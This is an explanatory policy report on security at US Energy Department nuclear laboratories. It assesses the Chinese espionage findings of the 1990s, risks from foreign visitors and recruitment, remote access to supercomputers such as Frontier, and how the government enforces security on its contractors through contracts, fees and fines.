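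Much of the committee's evidence was secret, but the committee made one argument in public. China had conducted only 45 nuclear tests by 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States. The committee thought 45 tests were too few for China to have developed small modern warheads by itself. Chinese tests from 1992 onward seemed aimed at such warheads, so the committee considered theft the likely explanation. The 1995 document then appeared to confirm it.

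The argument supports the claim that China had help, but it can't show how much. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, believed that China had made important advances without spying. His Chinese contacts told him that they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s but that a lack of supercomputers had delayed success until 1992, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. In *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky objected that nobody could separate the benefit of stolen secrets from that of published knowledge and China's own research. Nicholas Rostow, who had been the Cox committee's deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. If so, outsiders can't check them.

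The second report came from the Rudman panel, four members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board whom President Clinton asked in March 1999 to review security at the weapons laboratories. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites. They saw classified material, including the Chinese document. But their mandate was to review the department's structure and management, not to solve the W-88 case or assess what foreign weapons programmes had gained from the losses.

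The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that, for most of the alleged losses from the laboratories, the record supported plausible inferences, "but not irrefutable proof", about the source and scope of the spying and the route the information took. The board rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and could do little with it and the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W-88. It thought the actual damage was unknown and might never be known.

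This is weaker than the Cox verdict, but the panel also wrote that sensitive weapons information had certainly been lost to espionage. It could not establish who had taken the information, from which organisation, or how much it had helped.

The panel relied on a damage assessment that US intelligence agencies finished in April 1999 with help from weapons experts at the three laboratories. The agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons, mainly by helping it avoid unpromising designs. They did not know whether China had any blueprints. They also attributed China's progress to published sources and its own efforts, and saw no sign yet of new weapons in its deployed force. A separate panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed.

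The intelligence assessment deserves more weight than the Cox report. Warhead designers helped write the assessment, outsiders reviewed it, and its more cautious view of the source fits the FBI's later decision to shift its investigation towards the Pentagon. The Rudman panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the panel made no technical assessment of its own.

### Would anyone have caught a visitor?

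The National Academies used the same record to defend foreign scientists. Their committee wrote in 1999 that, to its knowledge, Fuchs was the only foreign national employed at a weapons laboratory who had been connected with espionage. The most notorious recent American spies, such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, were native-born citizens. The committee also saw no sign of significant recent losses through visitors or staff travelling abroad, and inferred that existing controls on foreign contacts had been generally adequate.

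The finding is narrower than the conclusion the committee drew from it. It does not implicate foreign nationals, but Peter Lee, a foreign-born citizen, had admitted two years earlier to disclosing classified information on a trip to China. The committee either did not consider that loss significant or recent, or overlooked it. Many people in the debate also confused foreign nationals with foreign-born Americans, which harmed Asian American staff who had done nothing wrong.

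A more serious objection is that the laboratories were badly placed to notice a spy among their visitors. GAO had found that the laboratories admitted people with suspected intelligence connections without a background check. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also reported weaknesses in monitoring visitors after they arrived. A June 1990 study criticized the government for having no central list of foreign visitors to its facilities. The department had a tracking database by 1992, but the laboratories often failed to enter visits in it and built their own systems. Counterintelligence officers were often part-time and inexperienced. In fiscal year 1997 the department budgeted only $3.7 million for counterintelligence and spent $2.3 million of it.

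The panel concluded that foreign agents could enter a laboratory without force by applying for a pass, and then start a conversation. Such a conversation would leave little evidence. No known case was discovered because a host or security officer noticed something odd about a visitor. Decoded Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs, and the W-88 loss came to light only because somebody gave the CIA a Chinese document.

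Some of the people responsible for catching spies may have been compromised themselves. William Cleveland, the FBI agent who led the neutron bomb investigation, became a counterintelligence official at Livermore after he retired from the bureau in 1993. He resigned in 2003 when his relationship with Katrina Leung, a paid FBI informant whom investigators suspected of also working for Chinese intelligence, became known. According to the Congressional Research Service, Leung allegedly told China about the neutron bomb investigation in 1990. A judge dismissed the charges that she had mishandled secrets, and she later pleaded guilty to lesser offences. Livermore said the FBI had given it no information that any of its classified material had been compromised.

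The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that visitors were harmless, but it is still some evidence, because visitors had much less opportunity than staff. They had no authorised access to classified work, so a visitor who wanted a warhead design would have needed a cleared employee to hand it over or talk carelessly. Visitors could more easily collect sensitive unclassified information and learn which employees might be worth approaching. The Cox committee thought China used the visits in this way, since senior managers of its nuclear weapons academy had toured Los Alamos and Livermore.

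The approaches to scientists that became public happened in China. Peter Lee gave his talks there, and Wen Ho Lee's visitors came to his hotel there. The Cox committee described another American scientist who was lecturing in China when his hosts pressed him for the solution to a weapons problem. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy, and saw at once that they had understood it. A ban on foreign visitors to the laboratories would not have prevented these conversations, although it might have prevented some of the relationships that lead to invitations.

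### Know-how that left legally

A physicist who spends three years at a laboratory learns which methods work, how to run difficult equipment and whom to ask for advice. If the work is unclassified and free of export controls, the physicist can legally take that knowledge to a job in China, whereas stealing a classified design is a crime.

Turab Lookman was a materials physicist at Los Alamos with a security clearance. In January 2020 he pleaded guilty to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his dealings with the Thousand Talents programme, through which the Chinese government recruited scientists working abroad. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

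Strider Technologies is an American company that searches public records for businesses and governments. Its report *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) used open sources to identify at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese government talent programmes. Strider linked some of the returnees to military work, including hypersonic missiles and warheads that penetrate deep underground.

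The study shows that China recruited scientists from Los Alamos over many years and put some of them to work on weapons. It is less informative about what they learned there, since they also trained at universities and worked elsewhere. It also counts the scientists who went back without comparing them with those who stayed and contributed to American research. A policy that excluded both groups would also lose the work of those who stayed.

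Congress has also examined joint research. The House Select Committee on China searched publication data, grant records and Chinese-language sources for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. *Containment Breach*, its December 2025 report, identified about 4,350 such papers, linked to more than 730 department awards and contracts. About 2,200 of the papers involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. Three months earlier, the committee's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) reported more than 1,400 publications from Defense Department projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of them with defence entities.

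The Energy Department numbers are large, but they cover a wide range of research. The committee's definition of China's defence base includes the armed forces, weapons companies and any university that the country's defence industry agency helps to run. Such universities also employ civilian scientists, so a paper written with one of their chemists can count the same as one written with a weapons institute. The papers came from university grants as well as from the laboratories. Many acknowledged only a laboratory's general operating contract, which, as the committee noted, makes it hard to tell how much support a project received. Some of the awards predate the two years the committee studied.

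Counting published papers can't measure lost secrets, because anyone can read the papers. The risk in collaboration is that the Chinese partner learns things that are never published, such as failed attempts and experimental technique. The committee's case studies are better evidence of this than its totals. One concerns a professor at Stanford and SLAC who also held a post with a subsidiary of China's main nuclear weapons complex. Another concerns an American professor with a long record of Energy Department research who worked with a Chinese institution for 12 years. According to documents that the committee attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, this partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Chinese officials may have exaggerated its contribution, but the documents show that they saw a military benefit.

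The committee also reported that the laboratories employed or hosted nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals in 2025. It said several department executives defended their presence by arguing, in effect, that the visitors would see how advanced the laboratories were, go home and tell their colleagues that China could not catch up. The committee called this "stunningly naïve". It is a poor argument for openness, much weaker than the National Academies' point that the laboratories need foreign talent and ideas.

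The committee found that the department's research security office, created in 2023, lacked full access to the department's grant data and had too few analysts who could read Chinese. It also found that the department did not check on grants after awarding them, even when it had required the recipients to reduce a risk. The department therefore had no apparent way to find out if a researcher began working with a Chinese weapons institute in the second year of a grant.

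The department did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press. In July 2026 Jeremy Ison, chief of staff to its Under Secretary for Science, told the same committee that the department took research security extremely seriously (*Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had already proposed a law to bar federal research money from partnerships with institutions controlled by foreign adversaries. The House passed it in 2025, but that year's defence bill did not include it. Scientists had opposed the measures as too broad.

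## How does open science limit the protection of computers and networks?

Many of the scientists who use a national laboratory never visit it. They log in from their own institutions to run programs on its supercomputers or collect data from its instruments. Guards and locked doors can't control what they access, so the laboratory has to do that through its computer accounts and network.

Laboratories keep classified work on separate computers, but the unclassified networks that outside scientists use can hold export-controlled data, companies' proprietary information and sensitive nuclear information.

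### Why a laboratory can't close its unclassified network

The department's networks gave more than 20,000 scientists in the United States and several other countries access to its facilities and supercomputers, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2000), an audit of the computers used for civilian research. An outside scientist typically connects from a machine that belongs to a university or company. The laboratory doesn't choose the software on that machine or know who else uses it. An attacker who steals the scientist's password there can log in to the laboratory as the scientist.

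Compromised passwords played a part in as many as 60 percent of the serious incidents at the laboratories. Two of the laboratories GAO tested relied heavily on intrusion detection, which searches network traffic for signs of an attack. Officials at one of them said this let them avoid stricter access controls. But intrusion detection does not protect against someone who logs in with a valid password.

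Connections between laboratories also helped attackers spread. In June 1998 a hacker broke into one laboratory from a compromised machine at another department site. Administrators had set up many machines to accept each other's users without further checks, and the hacker used these links to take over 40 to 50 accounts on more than 30 machines.

Outside scientists also bring their own software. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how users rewrite programs to run faster on a particular supercomputer and share them with other teams. Much of this software is open source and depends on other people's code. One data-mining package mentioned in the guide has 150 such dependencies. An ordinary office can limit its staff to a list of approved programs, but a supercomputing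 centre that did this would prevent much of the research done there.

Laboratories can't close their networks for long because research suffers. Four attacks in 1998 and 1999 forced laboratories to disconnect from the internet, and at least two of these interruptions disrupted research for as long as a week. Laboratory officials told GAO that such disruption could cost millions of dollars a day in lost research.

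Some of the faults that GAO found could have been fixed without keeping out any legitimate user, so openness did not excuse them. Some accounts had no password. One laboratory had posted detailed maps of its internal networks on a public website in March 1996, and they were still there in August 1999.

### What reviewers found at the weapons laboratories in 1999

The weapons laboratories also had unclassified networks with outside users, and their supercomputers were an obvious target for a foreign weapons programme. A country that had run few nuclear tests could use an American simulation code to compare designs without detonating them.

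The computers were valuable too. Danny Stillman's Chinese contacts had blamed a lack of supercomputers for delays in their warhead work, so a foreign programme might want to steal American codes or run its own codes on an American machine. The Cox committee's recommendations covered computer security and export controls on high-performance computers, according to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security*.

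In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the weapons laboratories' networks as "riddled with vulnerabilities". Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* reported that people in sensitive countries could still dial in to them without anyone monitoring what they did. Classified information had appeared on unclassified networks well after the Department of Energy drew up a corrective plan in July 1998. The department had taken 31 months to write and approve one network security plan.

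Wen Ho Lee was able to move files from a classified system to an unclassified one, and simple obstacles to such transfers were missing. A witness told Congress that the Department of Energy had rejected using different sizes of floppy disk for classified and unclassified computers because officials considered it unnecessary, according to Nextgov's *Computer security at center of DOE problems, top officials say* (1999).

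The department's inspectors, led by Glenn Podonsky, examined all three weapons laboratories that year. The hearing record, the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), includes Podonsky's testimony and a summary of the findings by the subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton. The inspectors found that an outsider could get into the closed network through the internet at two of the laboratories. At all three, people already on the system could move freely between databases, obtain passwords and read sensitive information they did not need.

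Hundreds of foreign nationals had accounts on these systems. Livermore had not applied the rules on foreign visitors to those who logged in remotely, because they were not on site. Upton thought remote access might be the greater risk, since it is harder to know whether the person at the other end is the authorised user. The practice stopped after the inspectors discovered it in 1999.

Podonsky testified that classified computers, by contrast, were generally well protected from hackers. Los Alamos had also installed an effective firewall to filter traffic from outside, which its managers had earlier resisted because it was inconvenient. A firewall does little to stop people who already have accounts on the unclassified network, including foreign nationals, and they were the main remaining risk at Los Alamos.

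These findings describe weaknesses, not thefts, and many of the weaknesses had more to do with neglect than with open science. Inspectors had reported most of them five years earlier, and according to Upton, managers at the laboratories and the department had replied that computer security was not worth the cost. The problem of authorised outsiders has more to do with open science, because a laboratory with remote users will always have some.

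### One remote user's path to a supercomputer

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs the supercomputer Frontier for open research. Suppose a Chinese citizen at a German university wants to join a materials science project at the facility.

OLCF first checks an applicant's purpose. It gives accounts only to members of approved projects, and the scientist who leads the project must approve each account. The project leader is well placed to know whether the applicant has a real part in the research but, like a visitor's host, usually wants the applicant to get access. Argonne's supercomputing centre relies on project leaders in the same way, and ALCF (2026) also makes them responsible for renewals and foreign-national approvals.

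OLCF next considers the applicant's nationality. Under its computing policy, it refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, citing export rules for computers. It also forbids other users to do work on its machines for nationals of those countries. China is not on the list, so this applicant can request "cyber-only" access, which covers the computers but not the site. As a national of a country of risk, the applicant must complete the department's long questionnaire and wait for the result of the indices check.

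OLCF estimates that approval takes 15 to 35 days for foreign applicants. That is probably too short for this applicant, because the same estimate appeared in a 2021 version of OLCF's instructions, *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, when the rules for civilian laboratories were looser. The German university must also have signed a user agreement.

Then the applicant has to prove their identity, which can involve completing a form in front of a notary. OLCF issues a token, a small device that generates a new code for each log-in, and the user enters the code with a PIN. A stolen password is no longer enough to log in, which removes the most common weakness GAO found in 2000. OLCF prohibits users from sharing accounts and disables any account it finds more than one person using.

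Once logged in, the scientist copies data to the system, prepares a program and submits it as a job. Scheduling software queues the job and assigns it to some of the machine's processors without checking what the program is for.

OLCF's policy limits users to their approved project and prohibits classified information and any work on weapons of mass destruction. But it makes users and project leaders responsible for knowing whether their data fall into a prohibited category. The policy gives honest scientists clear instructions, but a dishonest one can ignore it until somebody looks at the files.

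Every user must also reapply each year to keep an account, and OLCF disables accounts that have been idle for six months. Under the Department of Energy order, the laboratory must require foreign users to report a new employer within 30 days. If the change is relevant to the original risk assessment, the laboratory has another 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue access. But if a foreign user moves to a military institute in China and doesn't report it, the laboratory may not find out before the next renewal.

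### What each defence gives up

NIST has tried to adapt ordinary security rules to machines like Frontier. The public-comment draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) started from a standard set of 287 security controls for federal systems, added one, and adjusted or commented on 60 of them. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, again with 60 tailored controls. Many of the draft's changes relax rules that would slow the machine or interrupt its users.

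The 2024 NIST guide divides a supercomputer into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, and only administrators can log in to the management and storage zones. This makes it harder for someone with a stolen account to take control of the whole system.

The separation between users is weaker. They share the log-in machines, where one user can see another's commands. Often only file permissions and the operating system keep their data apart. An intruder who gains an administrator's powers on one computing node may gain them across the system, depending on how staff have configured it.

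OLCF deliberately gives each project a storage area that every user of the system can open, so that teams can exchange data. Project members have to remember which of their files belong there.

OLCF also keeps Frontier and its other main machines completely isolated from a group of "open" systems, according to a user guide from LCLS, the X-ray laser at SLAC. The open systems have their own networks, file systems and log-in machines, and users log in to them with only a password, according to OLCF's *Authenticating*. The centre can therefore offer easier access to smaller machines without exposing Frontier, but it has to maintain two sets of equipment and accept weaker log-ins on the open systems.

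The draft overlay recommends strong authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password when they enter the system. They may then move between its machines without authenticating again. Supercomputing centres often don't ask users to log in again during a session, because the interruption could disrupt a long calculation or download. As a result, an intruder who takes over an open session may be able to keep using it.

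One remedy in the draft is to lock the screen of the user's own computer if the centre can control it, but Oak Ridge can't readily control a laptop in Germany. The draft also relies on users' computers to scan files for malicious software before sending them to the supercomputer, because scanning a shared store of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) or more is often impractical. For outside users, that protection depends on another institution's rules.

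A firewall that examines all traffic can slow the transfer of very large datasets. Many centres therefore use a Science DMZ ("demilitarised zone"), a separate part of the network where dedicated machines send and receive scientific data without passing it through an ordinary firewall. The draft overlay suggests that a centre can inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. Staff can still detect a suspicious transfer this way, but the data may be gone before they react.

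The draft overlay allows users to run software they wrote themselves, because a list of permitted programs is impractical. It recommends confining that software to the access and computing zones and denying it administrative privileges. These measures limit the damage a bad program can do to the system, but they don't prevent a user from running a safe program for a forbidden purpose.

A machine that holds only unclassified research has to be fast and usable to serve its purpose, so these compromises suit it, but they would be much harder to justify on a machine that held weapons codes.

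### Do remote users escape oversight?

Chinese nationals used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025, according to a letter from Senators Lee and Cotton. The figure combines physical and remote access, without showing how much was remote, and the letter doesn't define what counts as one use. If each log-in counts, 20 scientists logging in once every working day would reach 5,000 in a year, but if each approved project counts once, the number of people could be in the thousands.

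The total may also include access that has since ended, because the ban at the weapons laboratories took effect more than halfway through the fiscal year.

The senators asked what the department was doing to reduce remote access by Chinese nationals, given its own finding that thousands of users worked remotely "with limited oversight". That finding covers remote users of all nationalities, and the senators did not name the document it came from.

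The claim is a weak description of how Chinese users get their accounts. They face the same indices check and questionnaire as a Chinese visitor to a civilian laboratory, and at OLCF they also need a project leader's approval and proof of identity. The main gap is that user research is exempt from matrix review.

The claim is more convincing about what happens after they log in. OLCF reserves the right to monitor everything on its systems and to read any file without notice, but this doesn't show how often it does either. The draft NIST overlay gives a lower priority to activity records from the computing and storage zones, where users' programs run and their data are stored, than to records from the other two zones. There is also no colleague nearby who might notice that the work has changed or that somebody else is using the account.

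Unlike visitors, remote users can't wander into off-limits areas or get to know staff in person, and their log-ins leave a record that conversations don't. Whether that record protects the laboratories depends on how often staff examine it. The number of remote accounts that laboratories reviewed or suspended in 2025 would therefore test the senators' claim better than the number of times Chinese nationals used a facility.

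## What security can the government impose on a laboratory that a contractor runs?

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the employees who review log-in records, escort visitors and lock up documents work for a contractor, so the Department of Energy does not command them directly. It can write rules into the contract, pay the contractor less for poor security, fine it or replace it. Since the 1990s, Congress, outside panels and the laboratories have disagreed about whether these powers are too weak or the department uses them badly.

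### One rule on its way to a scientist's desk

The Department of Energy's Order 470.7, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), requires staff with a security clearance to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information. It also requires security briefings. Deputy Secretary James Danly approved the order on 5 August 2026.

His approval was enough to bind the department's own employees. To bind a contractor, a federal contracting officer has to put the order's Contractor Requirements Document into the laboratory's contract, either through the standard clause on department directives or by negotiating a change. The contractor must then pass any applicable requirements on to its subcontractors.

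Next, the laboratory prepares a site security plan explaining how it will meet the order, and a designated federal official approves it. Approval gives the plan the force of a department order, so the government can fine a contractor for breaking a rule that the contractor's own staff wrote. Finally, the contractor briefs the scientist and collects the signature, without the scientist having to meet a federal employee.

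Only a federal official may accept any remaining security risk. But the official relies on the contractor's assessment to judge that risk, much as the people who approve a foreign visit rely on the host's description of the visit.

Order 470.7 entered Fermilab's contract 13 days after Danly approved it. Similar contract changes at Los Alamos have often taken much longer, according to a contract modification published by the Department of Energy (2026).

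| Rule at Los Alamos | Issued | Letter on implementation | Added to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security, revised | August 2023 | May 2024 | July 2024 |
| Insider threat | December 2024 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Baseline cybersecurity, revised | April 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 |

The letters suggest that Los Alamos began to follow some rules before the formal change. Even so, it took seven months to reach that point with the insider threat rules, compared with three weeks for the cybersecurity rules. Another order, on how to run the security programme, dates from December 2024 and was added to the contract 13 months later. The department cancelled it in August 2026, less than seven months after it was added.

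Even a rule written into the contract may change little. In October 1999 Representative Christopher Cox complained to the House Committee on Commerce that some of the Energy Department's 46 counterintelligence reforms were worded so that the Secretary could report success after issuing an order in Washington, whether or not the laboratories had done anything. At least 10 of the reforms were still unfinished.

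### Fees, fines and the loss of the contract

The government reimburses a contractor for the cost of running a laboratory and also pays it a fee. Part of that fee, called the award fee, depends on a performance rating. In principle, officials can use it to punish poor security every year without having to prove a violation in a legal proceeding.

Los Alamos in the 1990s shows how this lever can fail. Department inspectors found that the laboratory was not properly protecting classified non-nuclear parts of warheads. Los Alamos agreed to plans to fix the problem, but little had changed when the inspectors returned three years later, in 1997. They found the same fault in 1998 and 1999, when bad publicity finally seemed to prompt repairs. According to Fred Upton, who chaired the House subcommittee, the laboratory's annual appraisals had meanwhile rated its security excellent or nearly so, which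 increased its senior managers' bonuses. Good science elsewhere in the laboratory can't explain those payments, because the security ratings themselves were high. The officials who set the ratings were ignoring the department's own inspectors.

A government review in March 1998 found no adequate system of penalties and rewards "short of wholesale contract termination". Congress responded in October 1999 with section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act. Under this section, every Energy Department contract must provide for reducing the contractor's payment if the contractor or its employees break rules protecting classified or sensitive information, and must specify degrees of violation and the reduction for each. The section also lets the department impose civil penalties, originally up to $100,000 for each violation.

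The department took more than five years to write the procedure for these fines. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) took effect on 25 February 2005. The current version, in the eCFR's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

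1. The department's enforcement director investigates and can issue subpoenas.
2. The contractor receives a preliminary notice stating the violation and the proposed penalty, and has 30 days to reply.
3. If the contractor contests the notice, the department decides whether to issue a final one.
4. The contractor can then pay, ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge or choose a route that leads to a federal court.

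At a hearing, the department must show that a violation more likely than not occurred and that the penalty is appropriate. For contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency's administrator issues the notices after considering the director's recommendation. If the two disagree, the director may take the dispute to the Deputy Secretary.

The maximum penalty is now $187,668 for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a fault that lasts a year could in theory cost about $68 million. A single penalty is tiny compared with the budget of a laboratory such as Los Alamos, which does billions of dollars of research a year, but the contractor's fee is a better comparison because most of the budget only covers costs. The department can't impose these penalties on individual employees, although criminal law still applies to them.

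The maximum civil penalties differ because of when they were set, not how serious the offences are. The Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025) lists a maximum of $337,966 for mishandling a protected category of unclassified nuclear information, almost twice the maximum for a classified information violation. Both limits started at $100,000, but the limit for unclassified information dates from 1981 and has been adjusted for 18 more years of inflation.

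Non-profit contractors have further protection. The 1999 law limited the penalties on seven named organisations in any fiscal year to the fees the department paid them that year. They included the University of California, Princeton and a telephone company, AT&T, which had run Sandia. In 2005 Congress replaced the list with a general provision for non-profits, but section 234B still refers to the entities "specified" there. The natural reading is that the limit now covers any non-profit contractor. The limit probably makes universities more willing to run laboratories, since their fines for security failures can't exceed their fees for the year. It also means the government can fine a contractor less if its fee is small.

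The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) would have ended the procedure for fines after one year unless the department extended it. It gave rules on access to Restricted Data five years and left out the department's main nuclear safety rules, partly because contractors' protection from accident liability depends on them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal could still lead to the same result, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the procedure expired, Section 234B would remain in force because only Congress can repeal it, but the department would have no published procedure for using it.

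The government can also stop work. Freedberg reported in *The Science of Secrets* that in April 1999 the weapons laboratories shut down their classified computers for 12 days of security upgrades and training. A shutdown gets everyone's attention, but much of the burden falls on scientists who have done nothing wrong.

Replacing the contractor is the most severe and slowest step. It changes the senior managers and the organisation they answer to, but the buildings, the secrets and most of the staff stay where they are.

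### Rudman's diagnosis

The panel led by Warren Rudman thought in 1999 that the department's main problem was a lack of accountability. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, the officials always answered "It depends", according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Until that year, Sandia had reported to nine security organisations within the department.

The confusion came from how the department paid and supervised its contractors. Contractors reported to federal field offices but got their money from several headquarters offices with programmes at the laboratory. Freedberg found that other headquarters offices issued policy without considering those budgets or consulting their colleagues. Victor Reis, who ran the weapons programme and paid the three laboratories, said that only his immediate staff reported to him.

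With authority so divided, small problems could last for years. Rudman told senators that a broken lock guarding sensitive nuclear information took 35 months to fix, according to AIP's *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (1999). He also said that more than 100 reports on the department over 20 years had been ignored.

Officials could also wait out reforms, because the department's leaders changed often. It had nine secretaries in its first 22 years. One of them, James Watkins, set up a task force that criticised security in December 1990, but most of its proposals lapsed after a new administration took office. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list in 1996, which also lapsed when he left. The problem predated the department. In 1949 Admiral Gingrich, the Atomic Energy Commission's retiring security director, complained that the field offices held the power and that he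 did not control everything his job required.

The panel blamed culture as well as structure. It described arrogance and a low regard for security at both headquarters and the laboratories. It also found that department officials had resisted a presidential order on counterintelligence in 1998. It concluded that the department could not reform itself in a lasting way, even under an energetic secretary. New offices and lines of authority might be necessary, but the panel thought the attitudes of laboratory staff would matter more.

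The 1999 inspections partly contradict this pessimism. Managers at Los Alamos had resisted consolidating their classified parts and installing a firewall. According to the chief inspector, Glenn Podonsky, they did both once Secretary Bill Richardson made security a priority. Existing powers could therefore produce results when used. But the panel expected Richardson's successor, who would not have lived through the scandal, to care less about security, and a few months of improvement can't show whether the panel was wrong.

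The panel was less persuasive when it compared the department with NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It called their better record on security the result of "a controlled experiment of a sort". But neither agency designs nuclear warheads, so foreign spies had different reasons to target them, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference in security was due to organisation.

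### A new agency inside the old department

The panel proposed moving the weapons work into a semi-autonomous agency within the department or into a fully independent one like NASA. Rudman told senators that the panel preferred an agency inside the department because the weapons laboratories also did much non-weapons research with the rest of the department. All the panel's members opposed giving the laboratories to the Department of Defense.

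Richardson wanted more control from headquarters. He appointed a "security czar" to work alongside the counterintelligence chief he had inherited, and at first said he would recommend vetoing any bill that removed the weapons programme from his office's daily control. He forced Reis to resign for quietly supporting such a change, but accepted it himself within two weeks, with reservations.

Both plans promised accountability, Richardson's by making the laboratories answer to more officials close to him, and Rudman's by giving one director most of the authority, a separate budget and a guaranteed five-year term. Rudman's plan also suited the laboratories, which disliked the field offices it would have abolished. Sidney Drell, a physicist with long ties to the laboratories, had served on the panel, and Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, helped write the Senate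 bill. Their interest helps explain why a security scandal ended with a proposal to give the laboratories more independence from headquarters, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

The 1999 law that introduced the security fines also created the National Nuclear Security Administration, and the agency began work in March 2000. In May, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets were missing. The loss became public in June, and the drives turned up that month. Richardson said there was no evidence of espionage. He ordered encryption for classified drives, which the missing ones had lacked, and constant guards or alarms for vaults holding nuclear secrets. Rudman said officials had paid too little attention to his report, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*. The agency was about two months old when staff noticed the loss, so the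 episode is a better test of the department's response to the 1999 scandal than of the agency.

In 2014 a congressional advisory panel made a stronger criticism, concluding that the reform, as carried out, had failed. The panel was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US strategic nuclear forces. It found that the agency's partial separation from the department had duplicated staff without letting the agency make its own decisions, and that trust between the government and its contractors had broken down. The panel advised Congress to bring the agency back under a stronger Energy Secretary instead of making it independent. It also wanted overseers to spend less time checking individual transactions. Augustine's former company ran Sandia, so he was familiar with the contractors' point of view. But Rudman had also reported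 divided authority 15 years earlier, before the agency was created to fix it.

The department's rules and the agency's still overlap. The department's Order 470.7 applies to the weapons laboratories, but the agency's administrator can issue separate policies unless the Secretary disapproves them. The law that created the agency overrides the order if they conflict. The Los Alamos contract therefore lists both department orders and agency directives, such as the one on baseline cybersecurity.

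### Does it matter who the contractor is?

After the hard drives went missing, some members of Congress wanted to end the University of California's connection with Los Alamos because they saw the university as too academic to protect secrets. The inspections of 1999 are a small test of this idea, because the same office rated all three weapons laboratories within a few months. It rated Los Alamos, which the university ran, satisfactory. Livermore, which the university also ran, and Sandia, which Lockheed Martin ran, both received marginal, the middle of three grades.

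These ratings show that hiring a company did not guarantee good security. Sandia had weaknesses in the same areas as Livermore, including its unclassified networks, the protection of classified parts and access to places where staff used classified material. Its controls on foreign visitors were also weak. The ratings don't show that universities are better at security, because inspectors visited Livermore in May and Los Alamos in August, which gave Los Alamos longer to respond to the publicity about Wen Ho Lee.

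In 2004 the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all work because two classified disks seemed to be missing, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. By then the department had decided to open the contract to competition. Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit consortium of the university, Bechtel and other companies, won the contract and took over on 1 June 2006. It could earn about $79 million a year, many times the university's old fee, so the government had more money to withhold.

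Four months later, police answering a call at a trailer home in Los Alamos found classified documents and a portable computer drive. A former employee of a subcontractor had taken hundreds of pages home from a job scanning old weapons records. The department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left computer ports open, so staff could copy classified files. Los Alamos should have recognised this risk after Wen Ho Lee copied classified files onto tapes.

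In July 2007 the government proposed fines of $3 million for the university and $300,000 for the consortium. The university's was larger because it had run the laboratory when most of the faults arose. The Energy Secretary also ordered the consortium to correct the faults or face further daily penalties. The government had finally shown that it would use section 234B, but the consortium's fine was less than half a percent of the fee it could earn in a year. The most prominent person to lose his job was a federal official, Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, whom the Secretary asked to resign in January 2007 over security failures at Los Alamos.

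A company-led contractor ran Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge that processes and stores uranium, and a separate company guarded it. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the plant's fences and reached the outside wall of the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The inspector general found that cameras had been broken for months and that guards had responded badly to the alarms. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog, but some believed they could no longer make the contractor clear it because federal policy now relied more on contractors to check themselves. The guard company lost its work at the site. A new consortium took over the plant in 2014, but the competition that selected it had begun before the break-in.

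Los Alamos also changed hands again, after a waste drum that the laboratory had packed burst in an underground repository in New Mexico in 2014. The government paid the consortium only about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year, and the consortium later lost its chance to extend the contract. The penalty was for a safety failure rather than a security one, but it shows how much a contractor can lose when officials are willing to cut its fee. The amount withheld was nearly 200 times the consortium's 2007 fine. Triad, whose members are the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle, took over in November 2018. All three are non-profits, so the limit on fines probably applies at Los Alamos once more.

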